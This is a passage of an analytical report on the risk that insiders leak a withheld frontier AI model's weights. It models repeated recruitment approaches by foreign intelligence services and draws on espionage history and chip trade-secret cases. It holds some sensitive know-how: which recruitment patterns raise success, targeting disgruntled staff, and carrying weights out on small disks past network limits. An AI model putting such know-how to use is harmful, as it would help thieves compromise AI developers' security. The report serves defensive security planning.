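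Prosecutors also alleged, in arguing to keep Alfozan in jail, that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). They say the royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, repeatedly tried to recruit him for it, and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan allegedly answered that he would stay until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors say that after his arrest, a Saudi military official booked and paid for his family's flight out of the country.

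Investigators say they found dozens of recordings, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Alfozan allegedly sorted AI-made transcripts of some recordings by date and content. A court filing cited by AsiaOne alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

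The allegations against Alfozan are unproven, and the alleged link to a government is the weakest part of the case so far. His lawyer wrote in a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete. Magistrate judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail, troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, but granted release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

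The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing would take place on 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with the conditions of his release.

A job offer from a royal is legal, and nobody has shown that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings. Alfozan could have wanted them for his own career, if he made them at all. Still, the alleged messages illustrate why approaches are hard to recognise, since recruiting an engineer for a job can begin the same way as recruiting him as a spy. If prosecutors are right, the recruiter also kept asking after being told to wait, and he knew from the vesting date roughly how long the wait would be.

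OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. But if executives discussed where a withheld model would be stored or who would guard it, a recorder in that room could have captured those details.

Anthropic has described a different threat, from people who are not yet employees. In its S-1, a stock-market filing, it wrote that it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could put pressure on staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list fills about 94 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s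 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning about pressure is therefore weak evidence that staff have been pressured. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence because it describes past events, but Anthropic did not say how many there were, whether it hired any, or whether they worked for a government.

Constantin was summarising a Financial Times investigation into state espionage against large technology companies. Its other cases include a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state-backed economic espionage, told the newspaper that governments target big technology companies the same way they target countries.

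AI companies seem to fear that foreign intelligence services will target their staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put a former FBI official in charge of corporate security, and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory. These precautions don't show how many attempts there have been, and there is no public case in which a foreign service obtained a frontier model's weights through a recruited employee.

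### Treating foreign-born staff as suspects

Alfozan is Saudi, and most of the services in the official warnings are Chinese. A company that responded by keeping people from certain countries away from a held model would lose a large part of its talent. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States.

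The US government has tried concentrating on one country. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. MIT Technology Review examined the cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. Many cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions, with no allegation that they had passed on secrets. The department ended the programme in 2022, partly because it had created a perception of bias. In a survey published in 2023, 61% of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said they had thought about leaving the United States.

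A government can threaten an employee's parents much more easily if they live under its control, and intelligence services do look for people with family or emotional ties to their country. Ignoring this would leave the most exposed employees without help. But birthplace is a poor guide to who is exposed. An American-born engineer may have a spouse with family in Shanghai, while a colleague born there may have no family left in China. Money was also enough to attract Mallory, Hansen and the British pilots, who were all career servants of the countries whose secrets or skills they sold.

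Screening by nationality would also leave a company with too many people it cannot be sure of. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, said in an interview that no head of a frontier laboratory has 50 employees they can be at least 98% confident would not steal the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). He mentioned bribery, extortion and ideology as possible pressures. He calculated that even with 50 people who were each 98% trustworthy, the chance of at least one leak would be almost two-thirds. The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, and the 98% is only an illustration, but the result does not depend on the employees' nationality.

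A sudden ban could make matters worse. The June 2026 directive that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models also covered the company's own non-American employees, according to *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings. If a government imposed a similar rule on access to the weights during a hold, everyone who lost access would become a former insider on the same day, and some would have a new grievance.

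Suspicion also discourages people from reporting approaches. The FBI caught Hansen because a DIA officer reported him. An engineer who expects to be accused after mentioning a strange message from Riyadh or Beijing has good reason to delete it. A company can ask everyone with access the same questions about foreign contacts, debts and outside work, regardless of nationality, and promise that no one will lose their job for reporting an approach. Employees need to know, before any threat arrives, whom to call and what help the company will give if a relative is in danger.

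## How repeated approaches add up over the years

A foreign intelligence service needs only one person to say yes, and it can keep asking for as long as the hold lasts. Even if each approach has only a tiny chance of working, thousands of approaches can make at least one success nearly certain. How fast the overall chance grows depends on how much people differ in their willingness to help, which outsiders know little about.

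### The simple rule

Suppose every approach has the same chance q of ending with the person agreeing to help, and no answer affects any other. One approach fails with a chance of 1 − q, and n approaches all fail with a chance of (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one acceptance is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1%, the service has about a 10% chance of at least one acceptance after 100 approaches and an even chance after 700. In the running example, 200 people have access when the hold begins, and 550 have had it at some point by the end of five years. If the service approaches each person ten times, its chance of at least one acceptance is about 86% with the original 200 people and 99.6% with all 550.

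These inputs are illustrative. The official counts of LinkedIn approaches don't include acceptances, so nobody can work out q from them. The rule also treats each approach as a separate chance to say yes, although recruiting someone usually takes several approaches.

A bigger problem is that the rule doesn't account for who receives the approaches. It gives the same 86% if a service asks one engineer 2,000 times, even though an engineer who had refused 1,999 times would almost certainly refuse again.

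### What a refusal reveals

People differ in their willingness, so a refusal is evidence that the person who gives it is unwilling. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of being willing in principle, a willing person has a 10% chance of accepting any given approach, and everyone else always refuses. A first approach still has a 0.1% chance of success, as before. But someone who has refused ten times has only about a 0.35% chance of being willing, so an eleventh approach to that person is about a third as likely to succeed as a first approach to a stranger.

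| Approaches made | Chance of an acceptance if everyone has q = 0.1% | Chance if 1% have q = 10% and the rest never accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 each to 200 people | 86% | 73% |
| 20 each to 200 people | 98% | 83% |
| 10 each to 400 people | 98% | 93% |
| 10 each to 550 people | 99.6% | 97% |
| Unlimited, to 200 people | Practically 100% | 87% |

If some people are willing and others are not, the chance of success with the original 200 people never exceeds about 87%, however often they are approached, because there is a 13% chance that none of them is willing. The 350 newcomers raise that limit because any of them might be willing. A service with the resources for 4,000 approaches therefore has a better chance if it approaches 400 people ten times each than if it approaches 200 people twenty times each.

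When willingness varies, then, the service gains more from approaching new people than from approaching the same people again. The size of the advantage depends on how rare willing people are. If 5% of people were willing and each accepted 2% of approaches, the average would again be 0.1%, but a group of 200 would almost certainly include several willing people. The chance that at least one of the same 4,000 approaches succeeded would then be 96% among 200 people and 97% among 400. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth at an AI company. As long as the average stays the same, any differences between people can only lower the chance of at least one acceptance.

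The developer can't rely on long-serving staff being safer than newcomers, even though they may have turned down more approaches. It rarely knows who has been approached, and an employee who accepted an approach three years ago looks just like a colleague who refused.

### People who join late

The figures for 550 people are somewhat too high, because someone who gains access in the fifth year has too little time to receive ten approaches. Suppose the service approaches every current and former insider twice a year. Over five years, the original 200 people receive ten approaches each. The 350 newcomers, arriving at a steady pace, receive an average of about five, and those who arrive in the last year receive about one.

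That makes 3,750 approaches instead of 5,500. The chance of at least one acceptance falls from 99.6% to about 98% if everyone is equally willing, and from 97% to about 93% if only 1% are willing at all. That 93% is still higher than the service could reach by approaching only the original 200 people, however many times it tried. A service that noticed the pattern could also concentrate on newcomers.

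### When a refusal goes out of date

An insider's willingness can change over time, so treating it as fixed understates how useful repeated approaches are. Someone who refuses while happily employed may agree after a divorce, a failed investment or a quarrel with a manager.

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, used public records to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. About a third reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they began. An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the offence in 8% of cases, and a conflict at work or with another person in another 8%. Many records lacked this information, so the true shares may be higher.

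These figures cover only offenders, so they do not show how much a crisis raises the risk. If one in ten of their colleagues had similar debts, people in debt would have been more than four times as likely to offend as people without, but if a third did, debt would have made no difference. Either way, nearly everyone in financial trouble stays honest. Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, counts a total of 20 espionage arrests in 1984 and 1985, when such arrests were unusually common and millions of Americans had access to top-secret material.

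Wilder attributes espionage to a combination of a troubled personality, an acute personal crisis and an easy opportunity. A recruiter who notices a crisis can make it worse, which Wilder calls "ripening" the target. For example, a friendly consultant might encourage an engineer's resentment, or lend money that the engineer cannot repay. The service then partly controls q, and one well-timed approach may achieve more than dozens of routine messages.

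Suppose that 1% of people are receptive at any time, as before, but a different 1% each year. With two approaches a year to the same 200 people, the chance of at least one acceptance is about 85% after five years, compared with 73% when the willing people never change. After ten years it is about 98%, above the earlier ceiling of 87%. The real chance is probably between the two, because some people would refuse under any pressure while others would be receptive only in a bad year, and current and former staff will have more bad years during a longer hold.

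Someone in a crisis may also offer help before anyone asks. Among the offenders in Herbig's study who started after 1990, 59% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 people in that group, while friends or relatives recruited 11. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports an even smaller role for outside recruiters, who recruited or induced 14% of the insiders in its collection. The two collections cover different kinds of misconduct, but both suggest that a formula based on approaches leaves out much of the danger, since a developer that blocked every approach would still be at risk from volunteers.

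### Approaches that employees report

Each approach also gives the target a chance to report it. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, tested how often employees do so. In 2020 its psychologists posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and sent three LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company near Washington. They based the messages on ones that foreign services had used, and made each more suspicious than the last. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* puts the reporting rate at no more than 39%. If this means that 39% of the employees reported at least one of the three messages, the chance of a report per message was about 15%.

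A real campaign produced a much lower figure. In March 2022 a foreign talent programme, which recruits scientists and engineers to work for another country, emailed 57 MITRE employees. Only three, about 5%, told the security department, according to MITRE (2023). Others said they had deleted the email, ignored it or never seen it. An invitation from a talent programme is less alarming than a request for secrets, so employees may report more than 5% of approaches that ask for something plainly improper.

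To see how reports limit a campaign, let s be the chance that the target reports an approach. Each approach then ends in an acceptance, a report or neither. If the service stops at the first report, its chance of getting an acceptance before then is at most q/(q + s), however many people it could have approached. If it can keep going until the m-th report, the chance is:

1 − (s/(q + s))^m

The table uses q = 0.1% for everyone, and assumes that the service never runs out of people to approach.

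| Chance that a target reports an approach | Service stops at the first report | Stops at the 10th | Stops at the 100th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 15% | 0.7% | 6% | 49% |
| 39% | 0.3% | 3% | 23% |

Reporting can therefore be a very strong defence, but only if each report sets the service back. A fake LinkedIn profile is very easy to replace, and a service can lose a hundred without much trouble. An officer who travels to meet a source is much harder to replace, as China's Ministry of State Security found when Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun. So a report made late in a recruitment can do the service far more damage than a report of the first message.

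If the developer responds to a report by warning everyone else the same day and passing the details to the FBI, the next approach is less likely to work and more likely to be reported. The developer can quickly warn 50 people in the same building, but reaching hundreds of former insiders is harder because many have changed addresses and employers. Former insiders also may not know whom to tell about a strange offer. MITRE's figures come from current employees, so the reporting rate among former ones could well be below 5%.

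The table also assumes that all staff are equally likely to accept an approach and equally likely to report one. A careful service would start with people who seem unhappy and avoid those who take security seriously. This would raise q and lower s, making the table's limits too optimistic for the developer.

### From agreeing to stealing

An insider who accepts an approach may still fail to steal the weights. The recruit may have lost access years ago, or may never have been able to read them. Even someone with access may need a second person's approval, and still has to get the file out unnoticed. Some recruits lose their nerve or get caught. Among the 67 offenders in Herbig's study who started after 1990, the authorities intercepted 19, or 28%, before they passed anything on. The true share is probably lower, because the study could not include successful spies who haven't been caught.

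A theft that needs a second person is harder but still possible. In Carnegie Mellon University's collection, 11.5% of malicious insiders worked with at least one other insider.

Suppose that 5% of acceptances eventually lead to a stolen copy. With ten approaches per person and q = 0.1% for everyone, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% among 200 people and 24% among 550. When most recruits fail, having 550 people instead of 200 therefore more than doubles the chance of theft. The two groups looked almost equally exposed when measured by the chance of an acceptance (86% and 99.6%) because both figures were close to certainty.

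The 24% is probably too high, since most of the additional 350 people replaced someone who lost access, and a former insider is less likely than a current one to enable a theft. But the calculation assumes each recruit works alone, and a service with several recruits could have them work together.

### Grimes's model of how long groups keep secrets

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a group can keep a secret is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which tests whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed hidden. Its model covers whistle-blowing and accidental leaks from within the group, but not recruitment by a foreign service or discovery by outsiders.

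Let p be the chance that one person exposes the secret in a year, and N the number of people who know it. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as a constant yearly rate of exposure, which makes the chance that the secret has come out after t years:

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate p, he took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The scandals were PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI.

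| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure, compared with only about 42 at the FBI rate.

Grimes's original formula works only if the group size, N, stays constant. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had also used it for groups that shrink as members die. The resulting curves showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes accepted the point the same day. Robbins (2017) explains in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy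 theories don't add up* that the formula treated a group as if it had always been its latest size.

In March 2016 Grimes published the right version. As Grimes (2016) wrote in *Correction*, the yearly rate has to be added up over the whole period while N changes:

L = 1 − e^(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(t)) dt)

The correction did not change his conclusions about conspiracies, because he had based them on groups of constant size. It matters for a hold because the number of people who have had access grows. If that number rises steadily from 200 to 550 over five years, the corrected formula gives a 35% chance of exposure at the FBI rate. The original formula gives 47% because it treats all 550 people as insiders from the first day. At the PRISM rate, the corrected figure is below 1%.

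A range from under 1% to 35% is too wide to plan with, and the evidence behind it is thin. Robbins objects that three cases are far too few and that Grimes guessed the group sizes. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, though perhaps only hundreds of people knew about the programme. If 300 did, the leak rate p would be about 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large groups, which lower the estimated rate, because he was arguing that big conspiracies fail and wanted his assumptions to favour the conspirators. Anyone using his estimate to guard a secret would dangerously underestimate the risk of a leak.

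Another bias works in the opposite direction, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count those that never did. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that this makes the sample unreliable, and that the three cases have too little in common to yield a typical leak rate. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their results in medical journals. Grimes acknowledged that using only exposed secrets might make p too high, but thought his generous estimates of group size more than made up for it, which can't be checked with only three cases.

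The model now has a version for growing groups, but no better estimate of p. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the corrected formula to an imagined cover-up that drew in more researchers every week. Grimes based the leak rate on his lowest estimate from 2016.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Before Snowden, the AT&T technician Mark Klein and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney had all disclosed parts of the agency's surveillance, with little effect. Snowden succeeded because he brought documents. This is a serious objection to a theory of public scandals, but it should give little reassurance to a developer holding an AI model, because whoever receives a copy of the weights can test it by running it and does not need to persuade the public.

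## What other long-held secrets show about insiders

Grimes took his leak rates from scandals that insiders exposed to the public. A withheld model is more like the secrets that foreign governments or rival companies tried to buy or steal. The American atomic bomb project, decades of espionage by American citizens and thefts from Asian chipmakers left records detailed enough to compare with the arithmetic. If risk were proportional to the number of insiders, spies would be spread evenly among them, and cases would rise and fall with the size of the group.

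### The Manhattan Project's workers and spies

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to 125,310 active employees at its peak in 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found in a once-secret history of the project's personnel that it had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, nearly five for every job at the peak. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* also gives a total above 500,000. The personnel history's figure is for hires, so people who left and were rehired may be counted twice.

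Turnover explains most of the gap. Monthly turnover among construction workers averaged 20% at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and 17% at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants, it was still 6.6%, or almost 80% a year, several times the rate at any AI company discussed here. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

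Most Manhattan Project workers had little to give away. Only officials and top scientists knew what the project was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. Most of the known Soviet sources worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, even though it never had more than a couple of thousand employees at a time.

| Soviet source | How he got access | Began helping the Soviet Union | Investigators identified him | Public learned his name |
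|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist whom Britain sent to New York in 1943; moved to Los Alamos in 1944 | 1941, in Britain | 1949 | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, posted to Los Alamos in 1944 | 1944 | 1950 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Harvard physics student, hired by Los Alamos at 18 in 1944 | 1944 | 1950 | 1995 |
| George Koval | Army draftee, posted to Oak Ridge in 1944 to monitor radiation | By 1940, as a trained agent | 1950s | 2007 |
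| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, posted to Los Alamos in 1944 | By 1946 | 1955 | 2019 |

Even if 5,000 people passed through Los Alamos, four spies would be one in 1,250. Koval was one in roughly 480,000 people who worked elsewhere on the project during the war. Historians have identified a few other spies at its edges, such as Russell McNutt, an engineer who helped design an Oak Ridge plant, but they barely change the comparison. Investigators had less reason to look for spies among the construction workers, so they may have missed some there. But about 380 would have had to escape notice for the rate outside Los Alamos to match the rate inside.

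The spies therefore came mainly from the small core, but the core was growing. All four Los Alamos spies arrived in 1944, the year after the laboratory opened. Greenglass, Koval and Seborer, none of them senior scientists, came through a unit the Army had created to supply the project with technicians. An AI developer that suddenly needed more engineers with access to the weights would be hiring under similar pressure.

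Fuchs had been a Communist in Germany, but the British government sent him and vouched for him. American officials accepted its word, much as an AI developer accepts a cloud company's word about its technicians.

None of the five is known to have started spying after leaving the project. But Fuchs kept passing information after he returned to Britain in 1946, and in 1948 he gave his Soviet contact an account of early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. By then, cancelling his access to Los Alamos could no longer have stopped him.

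The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, before the authorities had arrested any of the five men in the table. Three of them were still not publicly known as spies almost half a century after the war. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) includes six people associated with the Manhattan Project among its 117 American spies. The study used only public sources, so it could not have included Hall, Koval or Seborer.

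The bomb was in some ways harder to steal than a model would be. Soviet scientists needed designs, measurements and production methods, and then had to build their own plants to make uranium and plutonium. Several spies helped because the scientists could check one account against another. A stolen copy of the weights would not need this checking. But the weights would be harder to steal in one respect, because no engineer could reproduce them from memory, as Greenglass could with drawings of parts of the bomb.

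### American spies since 1947

The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has studied American spies since the 1980s, and Herbig drew her 209 cases from its database. She included people convicted of espionage or a related crime. She also included people who were not convicted, such as defectors and suspects who died or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, later studied a narrower group of 83 people who had taken material belonging to the Defense Department, were arrested after November 1985, and had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial by the end of 2017.

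Volunteers outnumber recruits in both studies. Of the 207 people in Herbig's study whose route into espionage is known, 120 volunteered, 57 were recruited by foreign intelligence services, and 30 were recruited by friends or relatives. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 47 people offered material to a recipient and 24 were approached by one, with some people in both groups.

Money was the only or main motive for 102 of Herbig's 209 offenders. Loyalty to another country or cause came first for 52, and resentment, usually about work, for 27. Coercion was the main motive for only five, all of whom started before 1980. Money has become less dominant, and among those who started after 1990 it was barely ahead of loyalty to another country or cause, at 37% to 35%. High pay at an AI company would therefore remove only some of the usual reasons for spying, and it would not prevent resentment.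 In the study by Jaros and colleagues, a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decisions of 20 of the 83 people.

How long people had access before they started is harder to establish, but their ages suggest that many were well into their careers. The median age in the study by Jaros and colleagues was 35, and about half of the offenders in Herbig's most recent group were 40 or older. Individual cases vary widely. Randy Jeffries had been a messenger at a transcription company for two months when he took secret congressional testimony to the Soviet Military Office in Washington. Robert Hoffman retired after 20 years in the US Navy and then offered submarine secrets to FBI agents posing as Russians.

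Most of these people probably did not take their jobs in order to spy. Jaros and colleagues found evidence of such a plan for only nine of the 83. The other 74 apparently had no intention of spying when they were hired, so a background check at that point could not have found one.

### Spying after access ends

Hoffman had already lost his access when he offered the secrets. In all, 62 of Herbig's 209 offenders had no clearance when they started, but most of those 62 were not former insiders. For example, 21 worked with someone who had access, and 16 passed on unclassified information. Twelve, or about 6% of the 209, used what they had from earlier access. Ten of them relied on memory, and two had kept documents to sell later.

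Wood and Wiskoff's figure is much higher, at 26 of 117 (22%), but it includes people who were already spying when they left their jobs and carried on, as Fuchs did.

Ronald Pelton's case shows how much damage a former insider can do from memory. He left the National Security Agency in 1979 with serious money problems, and walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington the following January. He had taken no documents, but he told Soviet officers about a secret American tap on one of the Soviet navy's undersea cables. A few sentences were enough to ruin the tap, because the secret was its existence and location. Path knowledge about a model could be just as easy to pass on.

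Old knowledge can also stay valuable for reasons its owner does not foresee. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer in prison for selling secrets to Russia, began using his son Nathan as a courier in 2006, ten years after his arrest. He worried that his knowledge would become outdated. The Russians paid Nathan $47,000 and pressed for details of how his father might have been caught, apparently hoping to find a traitor in their own service. A former AI engineer's account of an old security investigation might interest a thief long after the company had replaced the systems involved.

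### A yearly rate for clearance holders

Of the people in Herbig's study who started offending between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a security clearance at the time, or about 1.4 a year. The number of Americans with clearances has been between 3 and 5 million since the 1980s. Assuming 4 million clearance holders, about one in 2.8 million became a known offender each year. In the 1980s, 50 clearance holders started offending, which makes the rate about one in 800,000 a year.

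These rates are too low, most obviously because they leave out spies nobody caught. Wood and Wiskoff point out that public sources also miss people who were caught but not prosecuted. They suggest that the Carter administration's 1977 decision to prosecute espionage aggressively may explain part of the later increase in the count. Herbig's study covers only American citizens, so it also leaves out foreigners who worked inside American organisations.

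Even the spies who are eventually caught can take a long time to appear in the figures. Of the 79 people whose careers Jaros and colleagues could date, 11 had been active for more than ten years before their arrest. Herbig and Wiskoff counted 150 offenders in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002). The total rose to 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2015, partly because old cases came to light. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer recruited by Cuba in 1983, was not publicly known as a spy until 2013.

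The same delay casts doubt on a trend that Herbig called heartening. Of the offenders who started before 1980, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who started after 1990. Counterintelligence may have improved, but someone who started in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015 could not appear in her data, so the most recent group is missing some of its longest spying careers.

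Two differences suggest that the risk per person is higher at an AI company than among clearance holders. Many of the 4 million clearance holders know nothing that a foreign government would pay for, which lowers the average rate, while an engineer who can copy a frontier model has something far more valuable. The government has also investigated clearance holders' finances and foreign contacts, and most AI staff have never been through such a check. Closer monitoring could offset some of the added risk.

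Only some of the ways spies removed secrets would work for a frontier model's weights. Ten of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues memorised material, as Greenglass did, but weights are far too large to memorise. Another 24 walked out with material hidden in a bag or under their clothes, and a few small disks can hold a frontier model. Limits on network traffic would not stop someone who had copied the weights onto such disks.

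### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

Large chipmakers are closer to AI companies in some ways, because they employ civilians who can resign and join a competitor, and their secrets are worth billions of dollars. Samsung has more than 100,000 employees in South Korea, and SK Hynix has about 30,000. Taiwan's TSMC has more than 80,000. Many of these employees know something about how their company makes its chips, but few know an entire process.

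In the most damaging known case, Samsung's process for making 18-nanometre DRAM, a common type of memory chip, leaked in 2016 to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company that has since won about 5% of the world market. 유 (2026) reports in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출* that Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won, more than a billion dollars, to develop the process. Estimates put the damage to South Korea's economy at tens of trillions of won, and critics contrast this with a prison sentence of six years and four months in the case.

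CXMT seems to have gained documents and people who knew how to use them. An engineer named Jeon had worked at Samsung for almost three decades, and TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) describes court testimony that the leak let CXMT skip years of research. In September 2026, a former Samsung manager appealing a long sentence for passing on the process admitted wrongdoing for the first time. According to 채's *"100% 삼성 것"* (2026), he told the court that the process CXMT had used was Samsung's. South Korean prosecutors have alleged that one departing employee copied hundreds of production steps by hand, which would have left no trace on Samsung's computers.

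In August 2026, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked secrets about image sensors to Chinese companies. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that he was looking for a new job at the time, including at Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon. Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information* (2026) adds that he had worked at SK Hynix's office in China and had printed or photographed documents from its internal server. He wanted to make himself attractive to a rival, so he had a reason to leak without an intelligence officer recruiting him. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 13 of the 83 people also hoped to advance their careers.

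TSMC's best-known recent trade-secrets case involves a former insider and his old colleagues. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, an engineer who had left TSMC for its supplier Tokyo Electron, and two others. They alleged that Chen asked the other two, who still worked at TSMC at the time, for information about the 2-nanometre process, then TSMC's most advanced, to help Tokyo Electron sell equipment. If the allegations are true, his friendships let him keep getting new information after his own access had ended.

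Across all industries, South Korean police recorded 9 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2021, 12 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. Police had made such leaks a priority, so some of the rise probably comes from better detection. Companies have reasons to keep a theft quiet, such as protecting their share price and their relations with Chinese customers. An employee who takes only know-how to a new job may never become a case.

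A chip process is more like knowledge of how to train a model than like the weights. It consists of thousands of settings and a great deal of experience, and a rival usually has to hire people who can make it work. A chipmaker's former employees therefore have much more to sell than a former AI engineer who worked on a held model. Theft of a chip process is also easier to discover in one respect, because the thief has to sell chips to profit from it and a competitor can take those chips apart, whereas a government that stole a model could run it in secret for years.

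### Is the risk proportional to the number of people?

Counting person-years makes the records easier to compare. One person-year is one person having access for one year, so a team of 200 people with access accumulates 1,000 person-years in five years. The table applies four rough rates to such a team.

| Record | Known cases | Chance of at least one in 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| US clearance holders, 1990–2015 | 1 per 2.8 million person-years | 0.04% |
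| US clearance holders, 1980s | 1 per 800,000 | 0.1% |
| South Korean chip workers, 2024 | 1 per 22,000 | 4% |
| Los Alamos, mid-1943 to mid-1946 | 1 per 1,100 | 59% |

The last two rates depend on guesses. The Korean rate assumes that a third of the 2024 police cases concerned chips and that the industry employed about 200,000 people. The Los Alamos rate assumes an average of 1,500 staff over three years. Doubling or halving these guesses would still leave a very large gap between the top and bottom of the table.

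Differences between the secrets probably explain much of the gap. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb badly, almost anyone doing technical work at Los Alamos had something to offer, and some of the spies saw themselves as helping a wartime ally. A held model far ahead of its rivals might attract a similar espionage effort. But the political conditions of the 1940s were unusual, so the 59% is not a forecast for an AI company.

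The number of people does not explain the changes over time either. Known cases among American clearance holders started about three and a half times as often in the 1980s as in the following quarter-century, though the number of clearances changed much less. South Korea's police cases tripled in three years, though its workforce did not come close to tripling.

Spies also influence one another. Wood and Wiskoff found that 43% of the people in their database acted with a partner or in a group. Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, brought him into Soviet espionage, and Velazquez recruited Ana Montes, who became the US Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. A formula that treats people as independent can therefore be wrong after the first recruitment. Under a two-person approval rule, for example, a dishonest employee might recruit the second approver.

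Newcomers add the most risk if people's willingness to spy is already settled when they arrive. The Manhattan Project fits this, since Fuchs and Koval were working for Soviet intelligence before they joined, and Greenglass and Hall began within their first year. The American studies suggest that people more often turn to spying after years on the job, in which case replacing one person who has access with another makes less difference.

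The American record also gives a rough idea of how much risk former insiders add. Among the offenders Herbig studied, 138 held a clearance when they started and 12 acted after losing their access. If there were as many former clearance holders as current ones, a former holder would have been about a twelfth as likely to start spying. The true fraction would be smaller if there were more former holders, as there may well have been, and larger if former insiders are harder to catch, as they might be.

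With a weight of one tenth, the 350 former insiders in the running example add as much risk as 35 current access holders, so the developer would face the equivalent of 235 people with access instead of 550. The weight covers only people who begin to spy, so it leaves out former insiders who unknowingly help a service choose its next target.

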